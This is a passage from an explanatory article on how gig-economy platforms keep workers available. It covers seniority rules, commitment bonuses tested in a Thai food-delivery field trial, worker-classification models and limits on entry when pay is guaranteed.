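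Workers must also believe that the platform will keep its word. In the small example, it pays the first two couriers $20 an hour at a stage when newcomers would work for $16, so it could save $8 an hour by replacing both. Ekbatani and Caldentey therefore recommend seniority for platforms that have a stable core of workers and can commit to public rules that workers can check. They point to Patreon, a membership site for artists and other creators, where early members permanently pay a 5% fee while newer ones can pay up to 12%. Patreon's early members get a lower fee, though, rather than a larger share of the work.

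Impatience further weakens the promise of better work later. When workers in the model discounted the future twice as fast as the platform did, outside funding became valuable again because the platform needed cash to pay early workers sooner. Seniority still did better than equal shares when credit was scarce. But a promise of better work next year would have almost no value to drivers as impatient as those in the multihoming study.

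### Paying people to commit

A platform can also pay for availability directly. In *Implications of Worker Classification in On-Demand Economy*, Hu, Zhang and Wang modelled a platform where full-timers decide in advance whether to make it their main source of income and part-timers decide on the spot whether to work.

Suppose a full-timer would have to give up a job that pays $160 a day to work for a platform. The platform pays $25 an hour for four busy hours and $10 an hour for six quiet ones, which also comes to $160, so she commits to all ten. The quiet-hour pay would not have attracted her on its own. If the platform also needs part-timers in the quiet hours, and they won't work for less than $14 an hour, it has to raise quiet-hour pay for everyone. Her day is then worth $184, so she gains $24 because the platform needs part-timers.

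Rules meant to help full-timers can backfire. If the law makes every worker an employee, part-timers leave, and the company may pay full-timers less or hire fewer of them. If the law sets a minimum for each trip but still lets anyone join, more workers come and each gets less work. Hu, Zhang and Wang proved in a queueing model that offering requests to full-timers first could counter both problems, and could leave customers and the company better off too. They also applied the model to California's ride-hailing market using calibrated figures. Part-timers, who make up 52% to 66% of the workforce in the studies they cite, would get the remaining requests. They also cite work by Krishnan and others that suggests a milder version, in which workers choose whether to join a priority scheme. Both workers and the company gained in that model.

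Only commitment bonuses, among these approaches, have direct field evidence. Sinchaisri tested them on a large food-delivery platform in Thailand in *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*. For two months, 30 regions rotated through different weekly bonus schemes. Varying the bonus by region and week avoided the distortions of an A/B test on individual couriers.

The schemes rewarded couriers for either hours online or completed orders. Some paid for each day separately, and others required couriers to qualify repeatedly over several days. Targets differed between three tiers of courier. Guaranteeing pay for hours online usually cost less per extra hour than paying bonuses for orders, but the ranking of the schemes varied between regions and tiers.

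Sinchaisri measured cost per extra hour online, which favours schemes that pay for hours. This measure leaves out a benefit of order bonuses, which give couriers a reason to accept orders they would otherwise refuse. Paying for hours also rewards workers who stay online but hide from requests, as some Uber and Lyft drivers did.

The same bonus also worked differently depending on the previous week's scheme. Sinchaisri argues that a generous week can build a habit of working, but can also raise couriers' expectations, making an ordinary bonus feel like a pay cut. A platform that tested each scheme separately could therefore choose a poor sequence.

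Multi-day schemes restrict workers' hours more than daily ones. Some multi-day schemes based on hours online included compulsory high-demand days, so a courier who had to stay at home on one of those days could lose progress towards the week's payment.

Platforms can also offer a reward in advance and take it back if the worker doesn't take part. Researchers tested this in 12 randomised field trials with a large on-demand platform. According to the University at Buffalo's *The surprising way to motivate digital gig economy workers*, the threat of withdrawal made non-monetary rewards more effective but made no significant difference to cash rewards.

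### When a guarantee limits entry

The amount of work available limits every guarantee. If 60 orders an hour pay $8 each, couriers share $480 an hour, enough to guarantee 30 of them $16 an hour. But if anyone can join and other people are willing to deliver for $12 an hour, they will keep joining until there are 40 couriers earning $12 each, and the platform can't keep its promise to the first 30.

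A platform therefore has to limit entry when it guarantees more than newcomers would accept and won't pay the difference itself. Paying the difference would cost $160 an hour with 40 couriers and $320 with 50, and the $16 guarantee would keep attracting more. Hu and colleagues cite research by Asadpour and others showing that a company's labour costs can grow without limit when a pay rule takes utilisation into account, and that the company may have to restrict workers' hours to survive. Platforms in New York locked workers out for the same reason.

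In Ekbatani and Caldentey's model, the platform hires as fast as it can until it reaches a target size, then turns everyone else away. Roughly, each extra worker has to bring in more new business than it costs to keep her. In their numerical example, the platform could grow to 135 workers without losing money overall, but it would then be worth only about a quarter as much as with 58. If the platform has to charge a fixed fee, it may also need to pause hiring before it reaches its target size. In one of their examples, a third worker raises the order rate only from 5.8 to 6, so the platform does better to delay hiring her until it has earned enough to meet its promises to the first two.

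When a platform promises tasks to particular workers, much of the harm falls on newcomers, even those it admits, because they get only the tasks that remain. Lo and colleagues' *Commitment on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, a study of volunteers who collect donations, offers limited evidence of this. The number of available donations affected the chance of quitting only among volunteers who might not find a match. Paid workers may respond differently, but newcomers would be the ones looking for work on a shrinking open list.

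Customers can also lose, because a platform that has promised all its tasks to existing workers can't find out that a newcomer would succeed on 95% of them.
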